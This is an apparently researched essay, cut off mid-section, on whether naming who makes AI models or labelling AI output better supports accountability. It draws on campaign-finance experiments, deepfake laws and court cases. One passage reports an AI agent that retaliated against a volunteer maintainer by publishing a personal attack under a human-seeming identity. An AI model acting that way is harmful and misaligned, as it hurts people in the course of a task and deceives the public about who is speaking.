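# Disclosing who made an AI model and disclosing what it produces: which supports accountability?

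## Two kinds of disclosure, and what accountability needs from them

Disclosure rules for artificial intelligence require companies, political campaigns and other organisations to publish information about AI systems or the material that people make with them. These rules are a mild form of regulation because organisations can still build or broadcast what they want, as long as they tell the public certain facts. Some rules require them to disclose who is behind a model or a message, while others cover what a model can do or whether a machine made an image.

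**Producer disclosure** states who or what is behind a model or message. It covers the name of the developer (the organisation that trains a model), the people who fund that developer or pay for a political message, and the sources of the training data. It also covers training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which some laws use as a criterion for which developers they cover. If a company builds on a model that another company trained, producer disclosure also includes the name of that original model, called the base model.

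**Content disclosure** is a statement about what a system produces or can do. The most familiar form is a visible label telling people that someone used AI to make or alter a picture, recording or text. Another form is a machine-readable mark, such as a watermark or signed metadata, which software can detect but people usually cannot see. Content disclosure also includes capability statements, which are a developer's published claims about what a model can or cannot do, usually supported by test results. Many of these claims appear in the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model.

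The division is rough. A system card may include both a description of the training data and test scores, and signed metadata can name the firm whose tool made a file. Incident reports and safety frameworks fit badly under either heading because they describe how a company behaves, which is what accountability is about. An incident report describes something that went wrong and what the company did about it. A safety framework sets out how a developer plans to test for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them.

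### Accountability as a relationship

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability narrowly. An actor is accountable when it must explain and defend its conduct to a forum that can question it and judge its answers, and when it may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single journalist. People often use the word to mean little more than openness or good behaviour. Bovens wanted a narrower definition because critics of the European Union kept reporting accountability deficits without an agreed way to tell whether one existed.

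The relationship has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what it did and, after a failure, why. The forum then questions the actor about whether the information is adequate or the conduct was legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgement, which may be favourable.

Scholars had disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include sanctions. Bovens thinks it should, because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from volunteering information. But he prefers the looser word "consequences", because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone and still win redress for people, and bad publicity can end a career without a formal penalty. The forum does not have to impose the consequence itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste, and parliament can then put pressure on the minister.

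Transparency alone does not meet this test. A company can post a long report on its website without being accountable to anyone, because no particular forum has to examine the report and the company does not have to take questions. Voluntary disclosure is harder to judge. Bovens allows an obligation to be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, but the actor cannot be free to give whatever account it likes.

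The definition also assumes that somebody can find the actor, which may not be possible with AI. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident involving OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. A volunteer maintainer rejected the change, and the agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. It used a human-looking identity on GitHub, X and its own blog, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. An "AI-generated" label on the attack would have been accurate, but it would not have given the maintainer anyone to question.

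Nguyen and colleagues draw the strong conclusion that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability unachievable however hard anyone tries. Their evidence on OpenClaw comes from three public sources about one system, so it illustrates the idea more than it tests it. They also accept that changing the arrangement can make accountability possible. A rule requiring operators to put their names to their agents would be such a change.

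### From publication to response

A disclosure that names the right party supports accountability only if it leads someone to act. The standard account of how this happens is the "action cycle" described in *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of eighteen disclosure policies, fifteen American and three international, on subjects from corporate finance to restaurant hygiene. In this cycle, a government requires an organisation to publish information. Users (shoppers, investors, voters, workers) take it in and change what they do. The organisation notices and changes its own practices.

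The cycle can break at any point, and even a complete cycle can fail to achieve the policy's goal. Suppose nutrition labels lead shoppers to pick biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat. In the paper's terms, the labels have had an effect, but a policy meant to reduce heart disease has not been effective.

Most failures occur at the user's end. Fung and colleagues argue that people use new information when it seems worth having, reaches them when and where they make decisions, and is clear enough for them to understand. The letter grades that Los Angeles restaurants post at their entrances meet all three conditions. The data sheets that American employers must provide on hazardous chemicals fall short, and in one study workers understood only about 60 percent of what the sheets contained. Clearer writing would not entirely solve the problem, because a worker who understands the sheet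 may still have no other job to go to and little hope of persuading a manager to use a different chemical.

This mechanism differs from the one Bovens describes. A diner who sees a C grade in the window and walks on helps to discipline the restaurant, even though the restaurant hasn't explained itself to anyone. An AI label could similarly make viewers trust a picture less without anyone having to justify making it. This influence through people's choices may be worth having, but calling it accountability requires a separate argument.

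### Does anyone read it?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, law professors at Chicago and Michigan, think mandated disclosure is a mistake. For *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they found several hundred disclosure mandates in the statutes of three American states, then surveyed the research on such mandates and concluded that they mostly do not work. People skip the forms, fail to understand them, or understand them and decide as they would have done anyway. Each new form also competes for attention with all the others. Ben-Shahar later wrote in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed".

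Plenty of evidence supports the part of the argument about reading. The law firm Linklaters asked nearly 20 British public bodies how many website visitors opened the privacy notice and how long they stayed. The firm's *Who reads privacy notices and why do we have them?* reports that hardly anyone looked, and that the few who did failed to read the notice properly. Even experts don't always read disclosures. Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book-length version of their argument, repeats their story of Judge Richard Posner, who signed the papers for a home loan without reading them.

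The usual reply is that the public does not need to read a disclosure if somebody reads it on the public's behalf. Hintze's *In Defense of the Long Privacy Statement* (2017) concedes that consumers are the least likely to read a privacy statement, but argues that advocates, regulators and journalists do read them, and that these are the people who ask hard questions and create consequences. Hintze was formerly chief privacy counsel at Microsoft, so the defence comes from the side that writes these statements, but the readers it describes are close to a forum in Bovens's sense.

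Disclosures in other fields also have people who use them. Political opponents can use campaign finance records, which Fung and colleagues think would help more if they appeared in real time. Investors and their lawyers read company accounts. Replying to Ben-Shahar and Schneider in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, Eric Orts of the Wharton School points out that a company can face private lawsuits and government enforcement if it lies in its financial disclosures or hides material facts.

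Ben-Shahar and Schneider anticipated this reply. They say companies would disclose without a mandate if there were enough careful readers to discipline them. A business can also satisfy careful readers without helping anyone else. The cable company Comcast, for example, let customers opt out of its arbitration clause if they wrote in within 30 days, which helped only those who had found the clause. Consumer watchdogs can get the information without a mandate, and often rely on product tests and customer feedback instead.

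These are good points about consumer contracts, but they apply only partly to AI. A company can give one attentive customer better terms, but it cannot limit the name of a funder or a base model to that customer once a journalist has printed it. The remark about product tests also applies better to content than to producers. An outside laboratory with access to a model can run it to check at least some of the developer's capability claims, but not to find out who paid for it.

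One of their warnings does apply here. A business that provides the required form in the required way can defeat a later claim that it hid an unfair term, so a disclosure that informs nobody may still protect the company that made it. An advertiser that puts a small "AI-generated" notice in the corner of the screen might well try a similar defence.

Bubb accepts much of the criticism but rejects the conclusion. Bubb calls for evidence on each disclosure separately, with no presumption for or against, because their effects can differ. For example, many American smokers ignored the printed warnings on cigarette packets, but one study estimated that Canada's graphic labels had cut smoking there by between 12 and 20 percent. Both the form and the aim of the labels mattered, since the pictures were meant more to put people off smoking than to inform them.

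### One advertisement, four parties

Political advertising shows how one kind of disclosure can exist without the other. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) cites a Wesleyan Media Project count of more than 220 advertisements with AI-generated material in the American midterm campaign, and reports that most did not disclose this to voters. In late October, Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) noted that no federal rule governed the practice.

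Take an invented case. A thirty-second advertisement shows a senator laughing while feeding veterans' letters into a shredder. It never happened. Four parties lie behind the film:

- A developer trained the base model that can generate video.
- A second company adapted that model for advertising work and, in doing so, loosened its refusal to depict real people.
- A political committee used the second company's service to make the film, then bought the airtime. It is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system to produce or publish something.
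- A donor gave the committee the money.

| Notice on the advertisement | What the viewer learns | Who remains unnamed |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | How someone made the scene | All four parties |
| "Paid for by" the committee | Who bought the advertisement | The donor and both companies |
| The developer's name | Whose base model lies underneath | The adapting company, the committee and the donor |

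Which name the senator needs depends on the complaint. If the complaint is that the film is a lie, the committee has to answer for it, and "paid for by" is enough. If it is that a concealed interest is buying the election, the committee's name may not reveal that interest, and only donor disclosure can. If it is about the loosened refusals, the developer's name sends the senator to the wrong company, because the developer can truthfully reply that its own model would have declined the job.

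Real supply chains are more complicated than this one. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, sort the participants into providers of infrastructure, data and models; intermediaries; firms that deal with users; and the users themselves. One firm may have several of these roles. Each organisation in the chain can add its own system prompt, a set of standing instructions that changes how the model behaves, and *Position is Power* (2025) warns that deployers and users will often not know what others have added. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the usual result, known as the problem of many hands, in which each firm takes responsibility only for the component it controls.

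Even a complete list of names would not settle who was at fault. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), some risks come from how several firms' products interact, and appear only once someone uses the system. The paper proposes dividing responsibility by what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. To do that, a regulator needs to know what each party did as well as who they are.

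The label is still useful. A viewer who sees "AI-generated" can discount the shredder scene at once, which they could not do from the committee's name alone. A labelling law also gives a regulator a definite rule to enforce when the label is missing. But the regulator can enforce it only if somebody has disclosed or discovered who the advertiser is.

Bovens's definition and the action cycle together suggest four questions to ask of any disclosure:

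1. **Does it identify a party whom others can oblige to answer?** A name is not always enough. It may belong to a shell organisation, or to a firm that had no control over the conduct in dispute.
2. **Can an outsider check it?** Enron, the energy trader that collapsed in 2001, was subject to detailed federal disclosure rules and still hid huge losses from investors.
3. **Does it reach someone able to act?** That might be a voter, but it might equally be a prosecutor, a rival campaign or a reporter, and it has to arrive while acting is still worthwhile.
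4. **Did a consequence follow?** This is stricter than Bovens, who requires only that the actor may face one. Over a few years, though, a penalty that nobody ever imposes is hard to tell apart from no penalty.

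## Naming the donors behind political advertisements

If an American committee broadcast the invented film of the senator and the shredder, viewers would see the committee's name on screen but might never learn the donor's. US law treats the two names differently. Political scientists have tried to measure how much the donor's name matters to voters, usually by showing people a made-up advertisement and varying what they learn about who paid for it.

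### What the law requires

Federal law has required written notices on political advertisements since 1971, and a 2002 statute made federal candidates' ads more transparent, according to *Ads and Editorials* (Lesenyie, 2024). Notices from outside groups follow a set form. *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising* (Dowling, Fowler and colleagues, 2016) gives the wording for an imaginary group called USA Forward, which states that the group paid for the ad and is responsible for its content, and that no candidate authorised it. A viewer who has never heard of the group would learn little from this notice.

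Donors appear in separate reports. Candidates, political action committees and super PACs must list their larger contributors. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums if they stay independent of candidates. Nonprofit "social welfare" organisations (501(c)(4)s) can spend on politics without publicly naming their donors. They can also give to a super PAC, whose report will then name the nonprofit but not its donors. Reformers call spending whose original donors stay hidden **dark money**. Disclosure also fails to help voters decide when donors' names come out after the election.

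Some states go further. Massachusetts requires groups to list their top five donors in the advertisement itself. In 2022 Arizona voters approved a law requiring any group that spends more than $50,000 on media about statewide candidates to name everyone who gave it more than $5,000. The DISCLOSE Act, a federal bill with a $10,000 threshold, was introduced in every Congress from 2010 to 2023 but did not become law.

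The constitutional basis for these rules is *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Supreme Court accepted three purposes for making campaigns name their contributors. Disclosure helps voters judge a candidate by showing where the money comes from, deters corruption and the appearance of it, and gives investigators the records they need to find people who break other rules, such as contribution limits.

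*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) allowed corporations to spend without limit on independent political advertising. The Court also upheld disclosure, reasoning that it lets voters "give proper weight to different speakers and messages". The Yale law professor Heather Gerken complained that the Court wrongly assumed people could trace the money. Nonprofits accounted for 42 percent of independent spending in the 2010 election, up from almost none in 2006.

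*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) made donor disclosure rules harder to defend. The Supreme Court struck down a California requirement that charities give the state the names of many of their donors. It held that a disclosure rule must be "narrowly tailored" to the government's stated interest, and that administrative convenience was not enough to justify this one. In Philanthropy Roundtable's *What Social Science Tells Us About Forced Donor Disclosure*, the political scientist David Primo, a critic of these laws, argues that the ruling greatly weakened enforcement as a justification for disclosure. That may go too far, since the case concerned charities' reports to a state office, not election spending. But a government defending a donor law now has good reason to show that the law works, and Wood (2021), in *Learning from Campaign Finance Information*, warns that the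 Court and the disclosure laws may come into conflict.

### Attack ads with and without names

Most of the experiments test whether disclosure informs voters. Dowling and Wichowsky (2013), in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, showed participants an attack ad from an unknown group and gave some of them information about the group's donors. Participants who had this information supported the attacked candidate more than those who didn't. The study also found some evidence that the effect depended on how the information was presented.

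Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, found that attack ads from unknown groups worked better than attack ads from candidates. One likely reason is that voters punish candidates for attacking opponents but have nobody to punish when an unknown group does it. Disclosing the groups' donors made both kinds of ad equally effective. After disclosure, groups funded by small donors did no better than groups funded by large ones, which makes it less likely that viewers were simply reacting against rich people.

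Both teams recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and in 2016 they ran a larger experiment together. Dowling and colleagues paid 2,020 people 40 cents each to watch a professionally made ad attacking a fictional state senator, Mike Erickson. Only the notice at the end varied. Erickson's rating fell by more than one point on a five-point scale whatever the notice said. It fell somewhat less when the notice listed four top donors and their gifts of $1.1 million to $3 million, but the difference from an ad with no notice was not statistically significant. The standard "paid for by" notice had no detectable effect.

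The experiment also tested a notice, suggested by Gerken, admitting that the group does not disclose its donors. This notice did not weaken the attack either, which conflicts with the headline of Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013), a report on Dowling and Wichowsky's experiment. Erickson won more votes with the top-donor notice than with the non-disclosure notice, a statistically significant difference. Dowling and colleagues call the top-donor notice a viable way to reduce the influence of group ads. Its effect in this experiment was small, though they point out that the script attacked Erickson's "special interests", which may have made everyone think about money and hidden some of the difference between notices.

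Abby Wood, a law professor at the University of Southern California, tested whether voters care about secrecy in itself. In a 2015 survey experiment, 504 people read about two candidates in a state senate primary. Julia Johnson shared the respondent's position on a 100-point left-right scale, and Pearl Conley stood 20 points away. Half the respondents also saw transparency grades. Johnson got a C because groups with anonymous donors supported her, and Conley got an A because she and her supporters disclosed more than the law required. The grades lowered Johnson's favourability and likely votes by about 9 points each, and raised Conley's by a little over 4.

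In 2019 Wood asked 1,490 people to choose between two candidates in each of six pairs, with the candidates' policies, qualities and fundraising records varied at random. A candidate who had discouraged dark money was about 6 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one who had its support. Breaking the disclosure rules lowered a candidate's chance of being chosen by 12 points. These effects mostly remained when the respondent disagreed with the candidate on policy.

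Respondents in both experiments learned how a candidate had dealt with the disclosure rules, but not the name of any donor. They treated this as evidence of character, and their ratings of the candidates' trustworthiness moved the same way. Showing voters how candidates treat the rules is a benefit of disclosure law, but it differs from the one the Supreme Court described. Its weakness is that respondents punished a missed filing deadline as heavily as contributions left out of a report, so a campaign with a careless treasurer could suffer as much as one that was hiding something.

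### When "who" stands in for "what"

The best evidence that knowing a name can replace knowing the content comes from California. In November 1988 the state's voters faced five complicated measures on insurance and lawyers' fees, none of them backed by either major party. Insurers spent more than $65 million on the campaign, trial lawyers $15 million and consumer activists $2 million. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, asked voters what the measures would do and what position the insurance industry took. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew the industry's position voted much like well-informed ones.

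A driver who wants cheaper insurance, and who thinks insurers want the opposite, can vote against whatever insurers support without reading the measure. On Proposition 103, the measure backed by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position voted within one percentage point of the well-informed group, while those who didn't know it differed from that group by 49 points.

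These gaps are partly a product of how Lupia scored knowledge. A reanalysis of the original data, published on the blog jbroad, found that respondents earned points for leaving wrong answers blank unless they also ticked "don't know". Under that scoring, more than half of simulated guessers would have counted as well informed. The reanalysis gave points only for correct answers and deducted them for wrong ones. The table shows the corrected gaps, with sponsors from the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll* and results from the newspaper's *State Election Returns*.

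| Proposition | Sponsor | Yes vote | Gap among poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position | Gap among those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Trial lawyers | 41.0% | 8 points | 31 points |
| 101 | A state legislator and an insurance executive | 13.3% | 3 points | 11 points |
| 103 | Ralph Nader | 51.1% | 3 points | 36 points |
| 104 | Insurance industry | 25.3% | 6 points | 18 points |
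| 106 | Insurance industry | 46.7% | 8 points | 35 points |

Each gap is the distance from well-informed voters who also knew the industry's position. The finding still holds in a weaker form. In the corrected data, voters who knew only what the measures did were further from the well-informed group on all five propositions than voters who knew only where the industry stood. With a stricter definition of "well informed", this is still true for four of the five.

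Some of that resemblance comes from the study's design, because the well-informed group used as the benchmark also knew the industry's position. The data came from a survey rather than an experiment, so voters who knew what insurers wanted may have followed the campaign more closely in ways the questions missed.

A name works as a shortcut only if voters already have an opinion about it, and few people would have one about a company that adapts video models for advertisers. Primo's review for Philanthropy Roundtable describes experiments by Broockman and colleagues in which voters assumed that interest groups they didn't recognise agreed with them. A voter who favours redistribution might then think better of a politician on hearing that Americans for Prosperity, which opposes it, had given that politician a perfect score. Primo also cites a study by Boudreau and MacKenzie, which found that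 donor information helped knowledgeable voters but sometimes led less knowledgeable ones, who most need a shortcut, to vote against their own interests.

### Does a disclosure law add anything?

Primo (2013) objects in *Information at the Margin* that Lupia's voters could have learned the insurers' position without any disclosure law. Groups publicise their views, their opponents publicise them too, and official voter guides print signed arguments for and against. On this view, a law is worth having only if voters learn something from it that they would not otherwise have known.

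Primo surveyed 1,066 registered voters in Florida in October 2010 about a hypothetical ballot measure on taxes and illegal immigration, based on a real one from Colorado. Group A saw only the text of the measure. Group B could also read ten newspaper articles, a voter guide and two advertisements. Group C had the same material as Group B, plus two articles that drew on campaign finance reports. Primo then asked everyone where 13 interest groups stood on the measure.

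Groups A and B got an average of 4.8 right, and group C got 5.7. Disclosure may not explain the difference, because only about one in ten members of group C opened either of the finance articles, the least popular items on offer. Primo therefore compared people according to what they had read. Members of group C who read only the voter guide got about 2.6 more right than members of group A, and so did those who read the guide and a finance article. Disclosure appeared to add nothing to what people learned from the guide.

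This second comparison loses the advantage of random assignment, since people who choose to read more probably differ from those who don't. Primo accepts this but expects the bias to make disclosure look better than it is, because the people who opened the finance articles were heavy readers of everything else. The detailed results give another reason to distrust group C's lead. Part of it came from people who opened nothing, who outscored their counterparts in group B by almost a full point. Disclosure can't explain that gap, because both sets of people had seen the same text.

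The experiment has a more serious limit for anyone worried about dark money, because many of the 13 groups had names that suggested their positions. Members of group A correctly placed two of the five groups that appeared only in the finance articles, which they had no chance to read. A voter can guess where Fuerza Latina stands on a measure against hiring undocumented workers, but not who pays for USA Forward. Primo writes that the survey was not designed to address funders who hide behind bland names, though the results were similar for the groups whose names suggested a clear position. The article states that the Institute for Justice, which brings lawsuits against disclosure laws, paid for the survey and that Primo presented the results as an expert witness in two such cases.

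Lupia measured how much knowing an interested party's position helped a voter, and Primo measured whether reports about money gave voters more of that knowledge. Both can be right if voters usually learn that position in other ways. They disagree only about the insurance campaign, where Primo thinks disclosure law can have made little difference. The campaign's history gives some reason to doubt this, because the industry passed money to organisations that looked pro-consumer, and a voter relying on names alone could have followed the wrong side. Lupia (1991) had already shown in a doctoral dissertation, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, that voters without credible cues can end up choosing the outcome they like least.

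Other experiments suggest that such disguises work. In one that Lesenyie describes, the fictitious Citizens for a Safer America was as persuasive as the National Rifle Association among people who liked the association. Across three experiments, Stafford and colleagues (2024), in *Online political adverts*, found that people could be more receptive to the other side's arguments when the sponsor seemed non-partisan than when the ad carried a party's badge. In a policy brief on different state rules, Lesenyie reports that in most cases adding the standard federal small-print notice, which doesn't reveal the funders, made no difference to an ad's effect.

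Voters weigh even an informative notice against everything else they know. For *Ads and Editorials*, Lesenyie had 327 students watch real ads about California ballot measures, some after reading an opposing editorial. The editorial shifted opinion every time, while naming a credible funder in the ad had small and inconsistent effects. The students were mostly liberal and well informed about politics, so other voters might respond differently, but the pattern is common. In a 390-person experiment cited by Primo, Thomas Robinson found that facts about a candidate's funding changed votes when people knew nothing else. Once they also knew the candidate's party, ideology and experience, the only funding fact that still mattered was whether most of the donors lived in the state.

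The case for naming donors is therefore strongest in primaries, local races and ballot measures, where party labels give voters little help, and for sponsors whose names conceal an interest that voters would recognise. In a contest between a well-known Republican and a well-known Democrat, a donor list may change very few votes, but it could still be useful to a prosecutor or a reporter.

### What it costs donors

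People like donor disclosure less when it applies to them. *Disclosure Costs* (Carpenter, 2007) surveyed residents of six states with ballot measures. More than 56 percent opposed disclosure of their own name, address and contribution, and more than 71 percent opposed it if their employer would also be named. A majority said they would think twice before giving.

*Political Participation and Civic Courage* (La Raja, 2013) reports a survey experiment in which people were more likely to hold back on giving if their neighbours and colleagues disagreed with them politically. Writing for the LSE (2015), La Raja reports that a rule disclosing gifts above $50 cut the average intended gift from $80 to $32, as people chose amounts that would keep their names off the list. Politicians seem to expect a similar effect. *Disclosing disclosure* (2014) describes a plan to warn potential donors to 2012 congressional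 campaigns that their details would appear online, and to see whether they still gave. The experiment never took place because candidates feared the warning's effect.

Wood and Spencer's *In the Shadows of Sunlight* (2016) found a milder effect on actual giving, using records of contributions to state campaigns between 2000 and 2008. According to Public Affairs Council's *Does Public Disclosure Chill Campaign Contributions?*, they used 175,000 contributions to compare 14 states that strengthened disclosure with 5 that did not. Donors in the states that strengthened disclosure were about two to five percentage points less likely to give again, though Wood puts the figure at about two in USC Today's *USC law professor has seen how corruption can lead to government failures*. This works out at fewer than one lost donor per candidate, and Wood and Spencer found no larger effect among small donors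 or people with unusual views.

Of these estimates, Wood and Spencer's deserves the most weight because it is based on actual donations. But their method follows people who had already given, so it misses those who never gave because of the prospect of publicity. The states they studied also made existing records more visible, which is a smaller change than naming donors who had expected to remain anonymous.

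An average can also hide severe harm to a few people. In the 1950s Alabama demanded the membership list of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation whose members had good reason to fear reprisals. Its membership in the southern states fell from 128,716 to 79,677 between 1955 and 1957, and Primo thinks disclosure demands caused part of the fall. The Supreme Court sided with the NAACP in 1958. Any donor law needs an exemption for people with similar reason to fear reprisals.

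For most campaigns, a high reporting threshold would prevent much of the harm from disclosure. Someone who gives $60 has a strong claim to privacy and little chance of buying influence, and La Raja suggests concentrating on major donors. Large donors also have reasons to stay anonymous. Primo cites Stan Oklobdzija's study of a dark money group that took part in a ballot campaign and had to reveal its donors after a change in state law and a lawsuit. The group supported a conservative measure, but its donors were much more liberal than those who gave openly to the same side. Oklobdzija thinks they may have feared for their businesses or reputations. Whether exposing such donors is a harm of disclosure or its purpose depends on how far rich donors should be able to influence a law without being questioned about their reasons.

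### Audits

Researchers have studied the enforcement purpose much less, although it comes closest to accountability in Bovens's sense. An official can compare a candidate's report with bank records, demand an explanation and impose a fine. Voters can then react to what the official found.

The clearest evidence comes from random audits that the Federal Election Commission, which administers these laws, carried out after the 1976 election. Wood and Christian Grose found that incumbents whose audits revealed violations lost support at the next election. Because the audits were random, the agency was not targeting politicians who were already in trouble. According to USC Bedrosian Center's *PIPE* Research, the theory behind the study is that voters learn about a candidate's character from audits, which therefore affect how both voters and legislators behave. The result supports Wood's laboratory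 findings with real votes, though from a period when far less money came from outside groups.

The audits pass all four tests from the previous section: a named candidate answers for the report, an outsider checks it, the findings reach people who can act, and voters impose a penalty. A donor list that nobody checks would pass fewer of them. But an auditor can only hold a campaign to what the law requires it to report. If a 501(c)(4) lawfully keeps its donors secret, even an honest audit of the super PAC it funds will confirm the nonprofit's name but won't identify its donors. Wood therefore recommends combining audits with notices about dark money and more basic work on closing the loopholes.

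## AI labels on political advertisements and messages

American states have moved faster than Congress on AI in political advertising. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counts 31 states that have passed laws on the subject since 2019, and activity has sped up sharply over the past two years. Most of these laws deal with how an advertisement was made, so a group with secret donors can comply without naming them.

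About 26 states now require a disclaimer on election deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of a person's voice or appearance. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026), using figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), reported in August that 29 states had laws on them in effect. Maryland bans them all year, Minnesota and Texas ban them for a set period before an election, and the other 26 require disclosure. MultiState's figures imply 25, because it counts Oregon's law as a ban too. Federal judges struck down laws in two more states, California and Hawaii.

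The required labels give viewers different information. California's AB 2355 requires political committees to state "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Vermont's law requires a notice that the material "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur", according to State and Federal Communications (2026). Vermont's notice informs viewers that the scene is false, while California's discloses only the use of AI, which would be as true of a harmless cartoon as of a forged confession.

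Most of the laws with a time limit cover the 90 days before an election, though Texas's ban covers only 30. Many exempt news organisations, platforms and obvious satire. Some states punish only people who meant to deceive, while others also punish distributors who should have known the content was fake.

Colorado requires a visible label and also requires the file's metadata to name the tool that made the deepfake and record the date and time. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) reports that Washington also requires metadata labels. In the invented case of the senator and the shredder, the tool's name would lead to the company that loosened the model's refusals. A reporter or a rival campaign might check the metadata, though few viewers will.

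### Kohls v. Bonta and other lawsuits

The leading case began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", published a parody, labelled as such, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video. In September he signed two laws against election deepfakes, and Kohls sued within minutes of the signing.

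One of the laws, AB 2839, applied to the people who post such material. It prohibited realistic fakes that showed a candidate doing or saying something that never happened and were likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. Anyone who received one could sue. The law allowed satirical fakes, and candidates' fakes of themselves, if they carried a disclaimer.

In *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), Judge John Mendez accepted that the state has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, and it let almost anybody sue. Mendez also held that California had not shown why milder measures would fail. The state could rely on defamation law and fact-checking, for example, or pass a narrower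 law against false statements about when and where to vote.

California replied that it was only asking for a label on satire. The plaintiffs' lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute report in *Kohls v. Bonta* that the judge rejected this argument too, finding that a compulsory disclaimer would "kill the joke" and was an undue burden. They also complain that the required text was too large to fit on Kohls's videos. The judge also found the law too vague, partly because California could not say whether the Harris video broke it.

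California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025, and the plaintiffs filed their answer in March 2026. Its arguments concern the other law, AB 2655, which would have required platforms to remove deepfakes that users reported. The same judge had ruled against that law earlier in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). A year later, Axios still listed California's election deepfake laws as permanently blocked. Kohls's lawsuit did not challenge AB 2355, the disclaimer rule for political committees.

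Minnesota's outright ban on political deepfakes has lasted longer than California's milder law, though for a procedural reason. A federal appeals court let enforcement continue because the state legislator challenging the ban had waited 16 months before asking for an emergency order (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026).

A Montana case is more directly relevant to ordinary labels. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) explains that the state requires a disclaimer on AI-made ads in the 60 days before an election if they depict a candidate or party with intent to injure its reputation or otherwise deceive voters. A committee run by former legislator Dan Bartel sent mailers with AI images of politicians holding pride flags and wearing pronoun pins. The pictures symbolised legislation that these politicians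 had supported, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *HLLI Sues Montana Over Restrictions on Political Speech Featuring AI-Generated Images* (2026). Voters could correctly learn from a label that no such scene took place, but they would still not know how the politician had voted.

Candidates and their allies complained to the state, and Bartel sued. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters ruled that the law probably violates the First Amendment. Her order protects only Bartel and the committee, although the headline of Lutey (2026), *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, makes it sound general. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, is asking a court to block New Mexico's disclaimer rule too. In its *Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Supporting Memorandum* (2026), its lawyers object to a "government-scripted" disclaimer.

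Courts have been more favorable to notices about who paid for an ad than to AI labels, and the Supreme Court upheld such funding notices in *Citizens United*. Part of the reason may be that the California and Montana laws targeted hostile fakes, which made them look like protection for politicians. A rule that covers both flattering and hostile ads would avoid that objection. It would still make speakers carry a message they did not choose, and a state defending it would need evidence that the message does some good.

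### Trust in the candidate

*In Disclaimers We Trust* (2024), from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, tested AI labels on about 1,000 people. The labels lowered trust in the candidate who ran the advertisement, whether the use of AI was harmless or deceptive. Kuckuk (2025) cited this report when presenting the NCSL's view of the research to Vermont legislators, who passed the state's law despite being told that the effects of labels are small, that wording matters, and that a label may hurt the campaign that uses it.

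The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) Foundation reached a similar result with a mock advertisement in which a mayoral candidate promoted his own record and criticised his opponent. The foundation made two versions from the same script, one with no AI content and one in which AI generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different viewers saw each version with or without the label "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

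Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that approval fell sharply as soon as the disclaimer appeared, even when the ad contained no AI content. Viewers also paid more attention and examined the ad more critically. Disclaimers in large type reduced trust, but many viewers missed those in small type. Viewers who knew more about technology were less likely to report a loss of trust.

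This evidence is weaker than the academic experiments because the foundation belongs to an industry that would have to add these labels, and the article gives neither a sample size nor the size of the fall. Its main finding does match that of the New York University study. Voters seem to treat the label as information about the candidate's character, much as Wood's respondents did when they learned that a candidate had broken the disclosure rules. But Wood's candidates had done something wrong, while a campaign that honestly reports using AI to clean up a soundtrack has not. It may still lose support that a less honest rival keeps.

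### Belief in what a picture shows

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan studied whether viewers believe a scene happened, which is a separate question from whether they think less of a candidate. In April 2025, they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, mostly about politics. Six contained real news photographs and six contained AI fakes that had circulated online, including one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. A third of the participants saw no labels. The others saw a label on three of the six fakes, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. After each post, participants judged whether the event had happened.

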